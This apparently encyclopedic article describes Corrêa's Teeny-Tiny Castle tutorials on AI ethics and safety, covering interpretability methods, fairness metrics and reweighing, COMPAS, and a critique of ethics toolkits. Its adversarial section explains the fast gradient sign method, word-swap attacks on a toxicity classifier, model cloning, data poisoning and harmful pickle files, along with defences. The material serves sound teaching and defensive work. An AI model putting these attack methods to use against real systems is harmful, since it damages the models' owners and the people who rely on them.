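# Teeny-Tiny Castle: Nicholas Kluge Corrêa's open tutorials on AI ethics and safety

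## What the Teeny-Tiny Castle is and how it came about

The Teeny-Tiny Castle is a free collection of programming tutorials on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). It is a public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and anyone can read and copy its code and documents. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa built it while he was a doctoral student at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where he also led a student and research group on AI ethics. The index on the *Teeny-Tiny Castle* page of his website lists 51 tutorials. Twenty teach machine learning from the beginning, and the other 31 cover topics such as finding out why a model gave a certain answer, measuring whether it treats groups of people differently, and attacking it to see how it fails.

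Corrêa wrote the tutorials for software developers. In *Teeny-Tiny Castle* (2024), the repository's README, or front page, he argues that AI ethics and safety are fairly new fields and that most developers do not yet know what tools these fields have produced or how to use them. So he works through problems from the research literature in code, such as algorithmic discrimination and model opacity (the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its outputs). For a broader survey, he sends readers to a catalogue of tools and metrics from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Newcomers can start with the introductory course, which begins with the Python programming language and goes on to build text generators with the architecture behind GPT.

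Nearly every tutorial is a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with short blocks of Python code. When the reader runs a block, the result (a number, a chart, an altered image) appears underneath. The reader can then change a setting and run the block again to see what difference it makes. The easiest way to do this is through Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks on Google's computers and shows them in a browser, so there is little to install. Fifty of the 51 tutorials have a Colab link. The other is a guide to setting up one's own machine, so a browser version would be of little use.

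Readers who prefer to use their own computer follow that guide and then install the supporting software listed in the repository. Corrêa wrote all the notebooks in Python 3.9.13, a version from 2022. Some also need a lot of computing power. In the notes to release v.03 of *Teeny-Tiny Castle* (2022), posted under his GitHub name, Nkluge-correa, he warns that training the example image model may take a while without a graphics processor, and advises readers who lack one to stop before 50 passes through the data.

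### The people and bodies behind the repository

Corrêa had a master's degree in electrical engineering when he began his doctorate in philosophy at PUCRS. He finished it in 2024, jointly with the University of Bonn in Germany. His dissertation, *Dynamic Normativity* (2024), is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human goals and values. The University of Bonn's page *Nicholas Kluge Corrêa* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the university's Center for Science and Thought, where he works on a project to develop ways of certifying AI systems.

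The group he led in Porto Alegre belongs to the AI Robotics Ethics Society (AIRES). Aaron Hui and fellow students founded the society in 2018 at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to AIRES UCLA, the original chapter. Mendez (2019) reported in the *Daily Bruin*, the university's student newspaper, that the society had more than 300 students and two further chapters, at Cornell and the University of Southern California. The PUCRS chapter was its first outside the United States.

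In June 2022, AIRES at PUCRS and the university's graduate programmes in law and philosophy sent the Brazilian Senate a technical note on three bills to regulate AI. *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei* (Sarlet, Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2022) describes the chapter as a research group in AI ethics and safety, with members from several disciplines and generations. Corrêa was its president, supported by two vice-presidents and an advisory council of 17. By then, its researchers had gone through more than 200 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from around the world. The note states that it gives its authors' opinions, not those of PUCRS.

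The Teeny-Tiny Castle was funded by RAIES, the Rede de Inteligência Artificial Ética e Segura (Network for Ethical and Safe Artificial Intelligence), a Brazilian research network. RAIES is supported by two public bodies, FAPERGS, the research foundation of the state of Rio Grande do Sul, and CNPq, the national research council. Corrêa named only FAPERGS in the 2022 release notes and added CNPq in the later README. RAIES also funded the research on ethical problem-solving, a framework for assessing the impact of AI systems. The repository is the practical part of that framework. Corrêa, Santos and colleagues' *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) lists the network as an affiliation for six of its eight authors.

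### The withdrawn guide of 2021

On 14 December 2021, before creating the repository, Corrêa posted *Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, a guide in English and Portuguese subtitled "practical tools for creating 'good' models". He wrote that few people had proposed ways to apply ethical principles when building AI systems, and that he wanted to narrow the gap between the principles and the technical work.

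The Portuguese version, Corrêa's *Ética e Segurança da Inteligência Artificial*, sets out twelve values that recur in AI ethics, from transparency to inclusion. It then follows a machine-learning system through its life cycle, starting with data collection, to find where problems can enter. His main example comes from Brazil, where, according to research by Nunes that he cites, 90.5% of the people police arrested in 2019 with the help of facial recognition and video monitoring were Black. He considers "the data are biased" too simple an explanation. He thinks machine learning has many hypotheses but few theorems, so engineers find out what works by trial and error and cannot rigorously predict how a system will behave on unfamiliar data. He therefore believes companies need safety engineers and ethicists who specialise in machine learning.

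Corrêa also limited the guide to the problems of systems already in use, leaving out the risks of more advanced AI and the problems peculiar to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The reinforcement learning problems include reward hacking, where the system collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted, and corrigibility, or whether people can still correct the system. He did think such problems might soon appear in real applications. The repository has much the same scope. Its index lists one introductory tutorial on reinforcement learning and no title on reward hacking or corrigibility. In Corrêa's tutorials, "AI safety" mostly refers to more immediate problems, such as a classifier that an attacker can fool, rather than the control of very capable systems.

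On 14 March 2023 Corrêa withdrew the guide, saying it contained "incorrect and outdated information". He did not specify which parts were wrong or name a replacement. The repository shares the guide's aim, but it had already gone through three releases by the time he withdrew the guide. The Portuguese text is still available on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, so people may well find it without learning that he withdrew it.

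### Releases and later changes

Corrêa has made three releases of *Teeny-Tiny Castle* on GitHub, v.01 to v.03, each a labelled snapshot of the repository. The last dates from 27 December 2022 and was still the latest in February 2025. The descriptions in the GitHub release list are almost the same for all three, so it is hard to tell from them how the collection grew in its first months.

After v.03, Corrêa's repository received at least 132 more commits (saved sets of changes) without a new release. Anyone who downloads v.03 today gets an older collection that differs noticeably from the one on the front page.

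The same gap affects citation. The repository has a 2022 record on Zenodo, an archive that gives research data and software permanent identifiers. Corrêa's suggested citation has used that record, number 7112065, since 2022, but he has changed the citation's year to 2024. A badge at the top of the README links to a different record, number 7485126. A scholar who cites the Castle would do well to add the date they consulted it.

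### What the collection contains

The index on Corrêa's website divides the tutorials into seven parts.

| Part | Tutorials | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Introduction to machine learning | 20 | Python basics, a neural network from scratch, time-series forecasting |
| Accountability and sustainability | 3 | Model reporting, tracking carbon emissions |
| Interpretability: image models | 4 | Saliency maps, activation maximisation |
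| Interpretability: language models | 8 | Integrated gradients, word embeddings, dissecting a GPT model |
| Interpretability: tabular classifiers | 2 | Models trained on the COMPAS data on reoffending |
| Fairness | 6 | Fairness metrics on credit and census data |
| Adversarial machine learning | 8 | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, model cloning |
| **Total** | **51** | |

About two-fifths of the collection is thus ordinary machine-learning instruction, with little in the titles about ethics or safety. This fits Corrêa's description of the Castle in *Research Projects* as a Python-based course that introduces machine learning and teaches how to make and use tools for certain safety issues. Of the 31 remaining tutorials, 14 concern interpretability, the study of why a model gave an output or what it has learned. Two of those 14 mainly build the image and language models that later notebooks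 examine. Accountability has the fewest tutorials of the ethical themes, with one on documentation and two on energy and emissions.

Release v.03, from December 2022, had a part on cybersecurity that the index no longer lists. Readers could attack a deliberately insecure web forum through cross-site scripting, which inserts hostile code into a page through its input fields. They could also crack weakly protected passwords and train a neural network to recognise malicious software. Corrêa warned in capital letters against trying the first two on other people's sites or passwords. Only the malware exercise used machine learning, and the rest was general computer security. The current part on adversarial machine learning focuses more on attacks on models themselves, though it includes an exercise on pickle, a Python file format that programmers often use to store models and that can carry harmful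 code.

The index also no longer includes two items from release v.03, a notebook on interpreting diffusion models, which generate images, and a small application for experimenting with prompts to language models. The introductory course has lost its glossary and its separate lessons on derivatives, tensors and the dot product, and has gained lessons on forecasting, generating text and putting a finished model online. The newer interpretability tutorials examine word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), a compact language model called DistilBERT, and a GPT model. Overall, the collection has moved towards language models, and perhaps towards readers who need less help with the mathematics.

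The reading material on ethics has changed less than the website suggests. Release v.03 opened with links to dashboards on AI ethics guidelines and on AI organisations' safety commitments, an outside tool that tracked large models and their risks, and a report on Brazil's AI bills. That report, by AIRES at PUCRS and the law programme, matches the note that Sarlet and colleagues sent to the Senate. The website index has none of these links, but the README on GitHub still has a table of five resources on AI principles, the risks of AI models, regulation in Brazil, facial recognition and the ethical problem-solving framework.

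Portuguese material has become harder to find. In v.03 Corrêa marked four of the language-model notebooks as available in both Portuguese and English: one to build a model, two to interpret its outputs and one to explore collections of text. The report on the bills was in Portuguese only, for which he apologised. The current index and README are in English and mention no Portuguese versions of any tutorial. English brings a larger audience, but Brazilian public money paid for the repository, and a student in Porto Alegre who reads little English will now find it harder to get started than with the 2021 guide or the 2022 release.

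Corrêa publishes the collection under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, even commercially, if they keep the licence and copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. A lecturer could translate the notebooks or rebuild a course around them without asking permission.

Corrêa's citation for the repository lists him as its only author, though others contributed to related work. According to the v.03 notes, AIRES at PUCRS organised the introductory course. In their 2024 paper, Corrêa and colleagues credit Corrêa with creating the framework's demonstration and related code repositories, and Dieine Schiavon, another member of RAIES, with helping to develop code repositories. They do not mention the Castle specifically there, so Schiavon's contribution to it is likely but uncertain. They also promised to keep supporting and updating their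 repositories. Corrêa was still editing this one in 2024, since its README cites that paper, which appeared online on 15 April 2024.

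## What the tutorials teach, with worked examples

The Castle's ethics and safety tutorials mostly apply published techniques to small models or well-known datasets. AIRES at PUCRS shares some of these models and data under the name AiresPucrs on Hugging Face, a website for AI models and datasets. One of the models, *Cifar-CNN*, sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. Its page has code for measuring the model's accuracy but doesn't list the result.

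The accountability tutorials teach readers to write model cards, which are short documents on what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. A model card is only as reliable as the developers' testing. Readers also use CodeCarbon, a Python package that estimates the carbon emissions from running a program.

### Explaining one prediction

Several of the interpretability tutorials trace a prediction back to the parts of the input that produced it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of one input, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The features with the largest coefficients in the linear model mattered most near that input.

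A saliency map uses gradients, which measure how much the model's output changes when each pixel changes very slightly. The pixels with the largest gradients stand out in the map.

LIME works with any classifier, since it needs only the predictions. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced it, non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. But the altered copies are a random sample, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. The linear model can also predict values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two ways to avoid this, but both make the coefficients harder to relate to the model's output.

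Plain gradients have a different weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation gives x no credit, even though x is the only input. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline and moves in a straight line to the real input, averaging the gradients along the way. For input number i, the attribution (its share of the credit) is:

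IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

An invented model multiplies two numbers, f = x₁·x₂. Its input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the points on the line between them are (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is the value of x₂, which is 3α along this line and averages 1.5. Multiplying that average by 2, the change in x₁, gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its attribution is also 3. The two attributions add up to 6, the model's output. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the end point would instead give 6 for each, a total of 12, which is twice the output.

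With this method, the attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, but their values depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), the same model and input give attributions of 2 and 3, which sum to 5 because the baseline output is now 1. An attribution therefore means little unless we know the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text, and advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero.

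The Castle applies integrated gradients to language models, including DistilBERT. The method takes fairly little computation, with 20 to 300 calls to the network for one explanation, but it is only one reasonable way to divide the credit among inputs. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the first number. Shapley–Shubik, a rival method from economics, splits the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". Researchers have since found more sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), these results strengthen the case for the method, but each set of conditions fixes the path and the type of attribution in advance.

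### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

If a saliency map reflects what a model has learned, scrambling the model should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They also compared maps from networks trained on the true labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise their training images.

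Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed, but two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After the researchers randomised many layers, a map of a bird still looked like a bird, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, were scrambled. With a black baseline, the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map whatever the model has learned. An analyst judging by eye could easily accept such a map from a model trained on random labels.

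This matters more for the Castle's saliency tutorial, which deals with images, than for its integrated gradients tutorials, which deal with text. The saliency tutorial is called "Introduction to saliency mapping with CNNs" (convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model). The title doesn't specify which kind of map readers draw, but plain gradients would be a sounder choice than guided backpropagation.

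Later researchers used the tests to repair methods and to check new ones. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the gradient-times-input method so that its maps responded much more to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the weight test to models that locate objects in pictures. The results varied between models, even with the same saliency method, so the paper recommends testing each combination of model and method separately. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced an image classifier, ran the weight test on its saliency maps, and reported that the maps changed a great deal. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still be a poor guide to the model's reasoning.

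### Measuring fairness

The fairness tutorials use data on credit cards, celebrity photographs and income. AIRES at PUCRS hosts a copy of the income data, *adult-census-income*, with 32,561 records from the 1994 US census. In this dataset, 24.1% of people earned more than $50,000 a year. A model that predicted that nobody earned more than $50,000 would be right 75.9% of the time but useless, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how a model treats people. The dataset is old, and Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset* page points to newer data that Ding and colleagues built to replace it.

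A fairness metric compares a model's results for different groups. Suppose a lender uses a model to assess 200 applicants, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified and approved | 45 | 24 |

The approval rates are 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this model would need a closer look.

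Part of the gap exists because more people in group A are qualified. Among qualified applicants, the model approves 90% in group A and 80% in group B, so the gap narrows to 10 points. Other measures favour group B. Of the people the model approves, 80% in group B are qualified, against 75% in group A. The model also makes the right decision for 88 of the 100 applicants in group B and 80 of the 100 in group A. A lender who reported only accuracy could say the model works better for group B, even though it rejects qualified applicants there twice as often as in group A.

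Someone therefore has to decide which comparison matters, because the code cannot. Hall (2019) makes a similar point in a notebook on testing credit models. He notes that US lenders compare outcomes between groups to meet fair-lending rules, but that this method relies heavily on thresholds the user chooses and does not show where a disparity comes from.

### Reweighing the training data

One Castle tutorial is about enforcing fairness with AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a Python toolkit from IBM. By 2019 the toolkit had more than 30 metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, according to Data Responsibly's *RDS Lab2* (2019). Some of the algorithms change the training data, some change how the model learns, and others adjust its predictions.

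Reweighing is one of the simplest methods for reducing bias. Before training, AIF360 weights each example according to its combination of group and outcome. The weight is the number of examples expected in that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

Suppose the lender now trains a new model on the 200 decisions above. The lender approved 90 of the 200 applicants, or 45%, so we would expect 45 approvals in each group.

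| Group and decision | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, approved | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| A, rejected | 40 | 55 | 1.375 |
| B, approved | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| B, rejected | 70 | 55 | 0.79 |

With these weights, both groups have an approval rate of 45% in the training data. No one's record changes, but a mistake on an approved applicant from group B counts twice as much during training as one on an approved applicant from group A.

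Reweighing equalizes the overall approval rates, as intended, but it also reverses the gap among qualified applicants. Their weighted approval rate is now about 83% in group A and 88% in group B, so group B is ahead by about 5 points, whereas before it trailed by 10. The new model's decisions may also still differ between groups, because reweighing balances only the data it learns from.

A bias remedy that suits one lender may not suit another, because bias depends on the domain, the task and the model. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "portability trap". A student who has run one AIF360 example should expect to measure everything again on new data.

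### Why fairness criteria conflict

The Castle also has a tutorial on COMPAS, commercial software that US judges and parole officers use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled data on the people screened with it in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025, *COMPAS recidivism prediction dataset*). The tutorial has the same title as a popular version of this data. According to Baselight's *COMPAS Recidivism Racial Bias* page, the pattern of the software's mistakes in the data shows bias against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants.

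Both sides could be right, because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants in the data. In an invented example, 50 of the 100 defendants in one group go on to reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. In both groups, a tool labels 80% of those who reoffend as high-risk, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend, so it treats the groups equally by both measures.

In the first group, the tool labels 50 people high-risk and is wrong about 10 of them. In total, 50 people in this group did not reoffend, so the false alarm rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. In the second group, the tool labels 20 people high-risk and is wrong about 4 of them. Here 80 people did not reoffend, so the rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. A person who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to get a high-risk label in the first group as in the second.

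No adjustment to the tool can remove this conflict while it still makes mistakes. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, c the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and v the share of high-risk labels that prove correct. Then:

false alarm rate = c × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

If c and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ too. The exceptions, a tool that never raises a false alarm and one that catches nobody, are of little practical use. Whoever uses the tool has to choose which kind of equality to give up.

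Another problem is that p comes from criminal records, which depend on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that machine-learning researchers tend to use criminal justice data to try out new methods, sometimes within a one-week deadline, and should handle it more carefully. COMPAS is useful for learning why fairness criteria conflict, but it is risky to draw conclusions about defendants from it.

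### Fooling a model with small changes

The tutorials on adversarial machine learning show how to make a model fail on purpose. One of them covers the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by a small, fixed amount in whichever direction makes the model's error larger:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x′ is the altered input, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, plus or minus, and ε sets its size. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the loss, whereas this attack uses them to adjust the input and increase the loss.

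A linear model shows why such small changes have a large effect. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights average 0.02 in absolute value. Changing one input by ε = 0.1 shifts the score by only about 0.002. But the attacker chooses the direction of each change so that all 1,000 shifts go the same way, and together they move the score by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, a shift of 2 can lower a prediction from 73% to 27%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.06 if the weights were all equal in absolute value.

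UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, from a University of Amsterdam course, applies the method to ResNet34, a widely used image model, with 5,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. The changes are about one step on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness, which people often cannot see, but they raise the share of photographs the model gets wrong from 19.1% to 93.6%. The correct answer is missing from the model's top five guesses in 60.5% of cases, up from 4.3%. Many of the mistakes are between similar classes, such as two kinds of fish.

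The attacker needs access to the model's gradients, which usually means access to the model itself. Text is also harder to attack this way because a word can't be changed by a small amount, such as 0.1. Attacks on text generally swap words or characters instead. The Castle has a tutorial on these attacks that uses the TextAttack library. AIRES at PUCRS also shares the *Toxicity Classifier* (AiresPucrs), a model that detects abusive comments. In its sample code, the model is labeled "the target of our attack".

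### Defending a model

The collection's main defence is adversarial training, with one tutorial for image models and one for language models. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model, gives the altered examples their correct labels and trains the model on them. Over time, the model learns to classify them correctly.

Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method roughly doubles the computation, because creating the examples requires an extra pass forward and back through the network. Training against a stronger attack that repeats the step ten times takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, which is a serious obstacle for a student on a free Colab account. The model also often becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. A model trained only against the one-step attack may still fail against one that takes several steps.

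Other tutorials cover risks that adversarial training does not address. Python's pickle files can carry harmful code, so developers should open them only from sources they trust, or use a format that stores only the model's numbers. An outsider can clone a model by sending it enough questions and training a copy on its answers. The owner can limit and monitor the questions and return less detailed answers, though this makes the service less useful to honest customers. Data poisoning means tampering with the training examples so the model learns something false or harmful. The best protection is to know where the data came from, restrict who can change it and check it for anomalies before training, but this is hard to do thoroughly when the data comes from the open web.

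## The authors' case for teaching AI ethics through code

Corrêa and seven co-authors set out the reasoning behind the tutorials in their 2024 paper on ethical problem-solving. They start from the principle–practice gap, the difference between the ethical principles that organisations publish for AI and what developers do when they build a system. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) cites an inventory of more than 160 guidance documents. But a developer who reads that a system should be fair still doesn't know which of several conflicting measures of fairness to compute, or what to do about a bad result. Corrêa and his co-authors think earlier frameworks mostly cover what developers should do and leave out how to do it.

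Their remedy is to show developers worked examples. They compare this with PyTorch, a neural network library that good documentation made easier to adopt. A developer who can copy a working notebook and swap in the company's data has much less to figure out than one who starts from a research paper. But the comparison is weak in one respect, because people came to PyTorch already wanting to build neural networks, and many developers have no such reason to measure fairness, however easy the examples make it. According to *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), studies show that industry practitioners seldom use the AI ethics toolkits they already have.

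There is decent evidence that teaching material is scarce. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 938 tools listed in July 2025 in the OECD's catalogue, which the Castle's README recommends. Educational tools were the least common type, and relatively few tools of any type dealt with explainability, security or environmental impact, three topics on which the Castle has tutorials. The analysis covers only what the OECD chose to list, and it can't show whether more courses would change how developers work. In Brazil, Ramalho's *Ética na Inteligência Artificial* describes the same gap between principles and practice and calls for rethinking how AI professionals train.

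Corrêa and his co-authors also argue from virtue ethics, which puts character and habit ahead of rules, that people learn moral behaviour by practising it. Van Maanen's *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (2022) provides some support. It retells the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served in the 1970s on a US commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. The commissioners usually agreed about specific cases and began to differ only when they turned to moral theory. If that is typical, a worked case is a better place to start than a list of values. Still, developers practise only part of their moral judgement in a notebook, because its author has already chosen the dataset and usually the groups and the metric.

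### From survey to tutorial

Ethical problem-solving takes a company from a description of its product to code its developers can use. Suppose a Brazilian lender wants to assess a model that screens loan applications. (The lender and its scores are invented.)

A short preliminary survey determines which of four impact surveys the lender must complete. The four cover privacy and data protection, children and adolescents, discrimination, and consumer rights. Corrêa and colleagues based them on Brazilian laws, including the General Data Protection Law and the Consumer Defense Code. The lender has to take the privacy survey because it handles personal data. Presumably it would also need the surveys on discrimination and consumer rights, and could skip the one on children.

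The answers earn points under at least three ethical principles, and the scoring is simple:

principle score = points scored ÷ maximum possible points

survey score = sum of the principle scores ÷ number of principles

Suppose the lender's answers to the privacy survey earn 12 of 20 points for privacy, 8 of 10 for transparency and 4 of 10 for accountability. Its scores for these principles are then 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and its survey score is their average, 0.6. A company with 0.6 on every principle would get the same average, so the separate scores are more useful. The lender also fills in a questionnaire called Ethical Troubleshoot, which includes open questions about the system's purpose, unintended uses and audience.

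All of this goes to human evaluators, ideally an ethics board. They rate the system's impact as low, intermediate or high on six principles that Corrêa's team drew from its review of AI guidelines: fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, truthfulness and sustainability. The scores inform the ratings, but the evaluators have to use their judgement. For instance, accountability has a score in the privacy survey but isn't one of the six principles.

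Suppose the board rates the loan model high on fairness. The lender receives its scores, a written report from the board and recommendations in three steps, called WHY, SHOULD and HOW. WHY, which is the same for every rating, explains what fairness is and describes well-known cases where its absence caused trouble. SHOULD lists what the lender ought to do, given the high rating. HOW supplies tools, along with tutorials from the Castle that demonstrate them. The lender's developers could open a fairness notebook that uses credit data, compare approval and error rates between groups, and then run the same code on their own applicants. If they found a large gap, they could try reweighing with the AI Fairness 360 notebook.

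The Castle covers some principles much better than others. It has plenty on fairness, and its tutorials on interpretability and attacks help with transparency and reliability, respectively. But the index has no section on privacy or truthfulness, so a company with a high rating on either would need to find most of its tools elsewhere.

Corrêa and his co-authors want to offer the whole process as an online platform. They have published what they call a "simple demonstration", and the code's README describes the full version as under development. In March 2026 the project page, *Ethical Problem-Solving*, still linked only to the demonstration, the paper and the code. The demonstration has no board. The user picks the rating and goes straight to the recommendations.

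### An experiment on codes of ethics

Developers would have less need of tutorials if reading principles were enough to change what they do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others read that it followed the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to the same 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure.

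The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university, that the team was "unable to find any effect". In one scenario, participants could copy work data to a personal drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code.

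The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, since it had only about 50 professionals in each group. In a scenario on intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who did not. Even that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code to follow.

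So the result gives Corrêa's argument limited support. It is a reason to doubt that another list of principles will achieve much, but the experiment didn't test whether tutorials do better.

McNamara and colleagues did find a hint that knowing about past scandals might help. One scenario resembled Dieselgate, the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to meet pollution limits only during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had said they would write such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to (p = 0.013). The 19 may simply have cared more about ethics to begin with, since the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story. If the effect is real, though, it is a reason to teach developers about past scandals. That teaching belongs to the WHY step of ethical problem-solving, whereas the Castle's notebooks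 are the HOW step.

### The toolbox mentality and ethics washing

Corrêa and his co-authors raise the main objection to their own approach, warning of a "toolbox mentality" in which developers correct a metric but leave the cause of the inequality in place. For example, reweighing the lender's data does not address why fewer people in one group qualify for loans, which might be lower wages or a history of refusals.

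Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) go further in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, arguing that fairness belongs to social systems, such as courts and labour markets, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a property of the software inside them. For example, the developers of a tool that scores defendants' risk might guarantee that racial disparities stay below a certain level if judges follow the scores. But judges sometimes overrule the scores, and if they do so more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the code is the same.

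The four-fifths rule has a similar limit. As Selbst and colleagues explain, failing it is only the first step in a US discrimination case. The court then asks whether the employer's test was related to the job and necessary for the business, and whether the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. A notebook can calculate the ratio, but answering the court's questions requires evidence about the job and the employer. Selbst and colleagues also worry that people who start from the technology never ask whether they should build it.

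Workplaces are another obstacle. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) studied 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that they largely treated ethics as technical work for individual practitioners. Few offered guidance on involving people outside the technical team or dealing with power inside a company. The toolkits were collected in 2021, before the Castle existed, but the description fits it fairly well. A developer who finds that the loan model rejects too many qualified applicants still has to persuade a manager to delay the launch.

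Corrêa and his co-authors also accept that outside ethics services can become ethics washing, where a company uses ethics to look responsible without changing much. Van Maanen thinks the usual focus on principles makes this easier, and notes that companies can choose the principles that restrict them least. Impact surveys carry a similar risk. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* points out that organisations usually assess themselves and publicise the results. The review leaves open whether transparency and consultation are enough to prevent abuse or independent or government oversight is needed. Fairness metrics can be abused in the same way. According to *Equity Bias* (2026), companies may show that they comply with an audit while avoiding questions about surveillance or the exploitation of workers.

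### How far the authors' reply succeeds

The authors reply mainly through the design of ethical problem-solving. People decide the ratings, open questions cover matters that a score would miss, and the code comes last. The surveys are based on binding laws, which also makes it harder for a company to pick a convenient standard. Corrêa and colleagues state that the results are not a certificate of ethical practice, so a company that used them as one would be ignoring the terms.

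This is a reasonable answer to the narrower version of the toolbox objection. A lender that followed every step would have to think about whom its model affects before anyone opened a notebook. The answer to ethics washing is weaker, because it depends on how independent and powerful the board is. Morley and colleagues, who worked out the theory of "ethics as a service" in 2021, wanted an independent board to audit the whole company regularly, developers to justify their decisions in public, and a way to shut down systems that broke the agreed principles. Even then, they wrote that it remained to be seen whether the idea would work. In the process Corrêa and his co-authors published, the board rates the system and writes a report, and the company decides what to do next. The board can say that the lender shouldn't use a model at all, but the published steps give it no power to stop the project.

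The reply also does little for people who use the Castle on its own. Anyone can find the AI Fairness 360 notebook on GitHub and use it to improve a metric without completing a survey or consulting a board. The worked examples the authors argue for make this more likely, because the easier the notebooks are to use, the less reason a busy developer has to go through the slower steps first. A partial fix would be to put a few of the survey's questions at the top of each fairness notebook, starting with who will act on the model's predictions and whether the decision needs a model.

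## How well the collection serves as teaching material on AI safety

There seems to be no published study of people learning from the Teeny-Tiny Castle, and no public record of a course that has adopted it. In a 2024 paper, Corrêa and colleagues illustrated ethical problem-solving with a hypothetical company and left testing the full framework for later.

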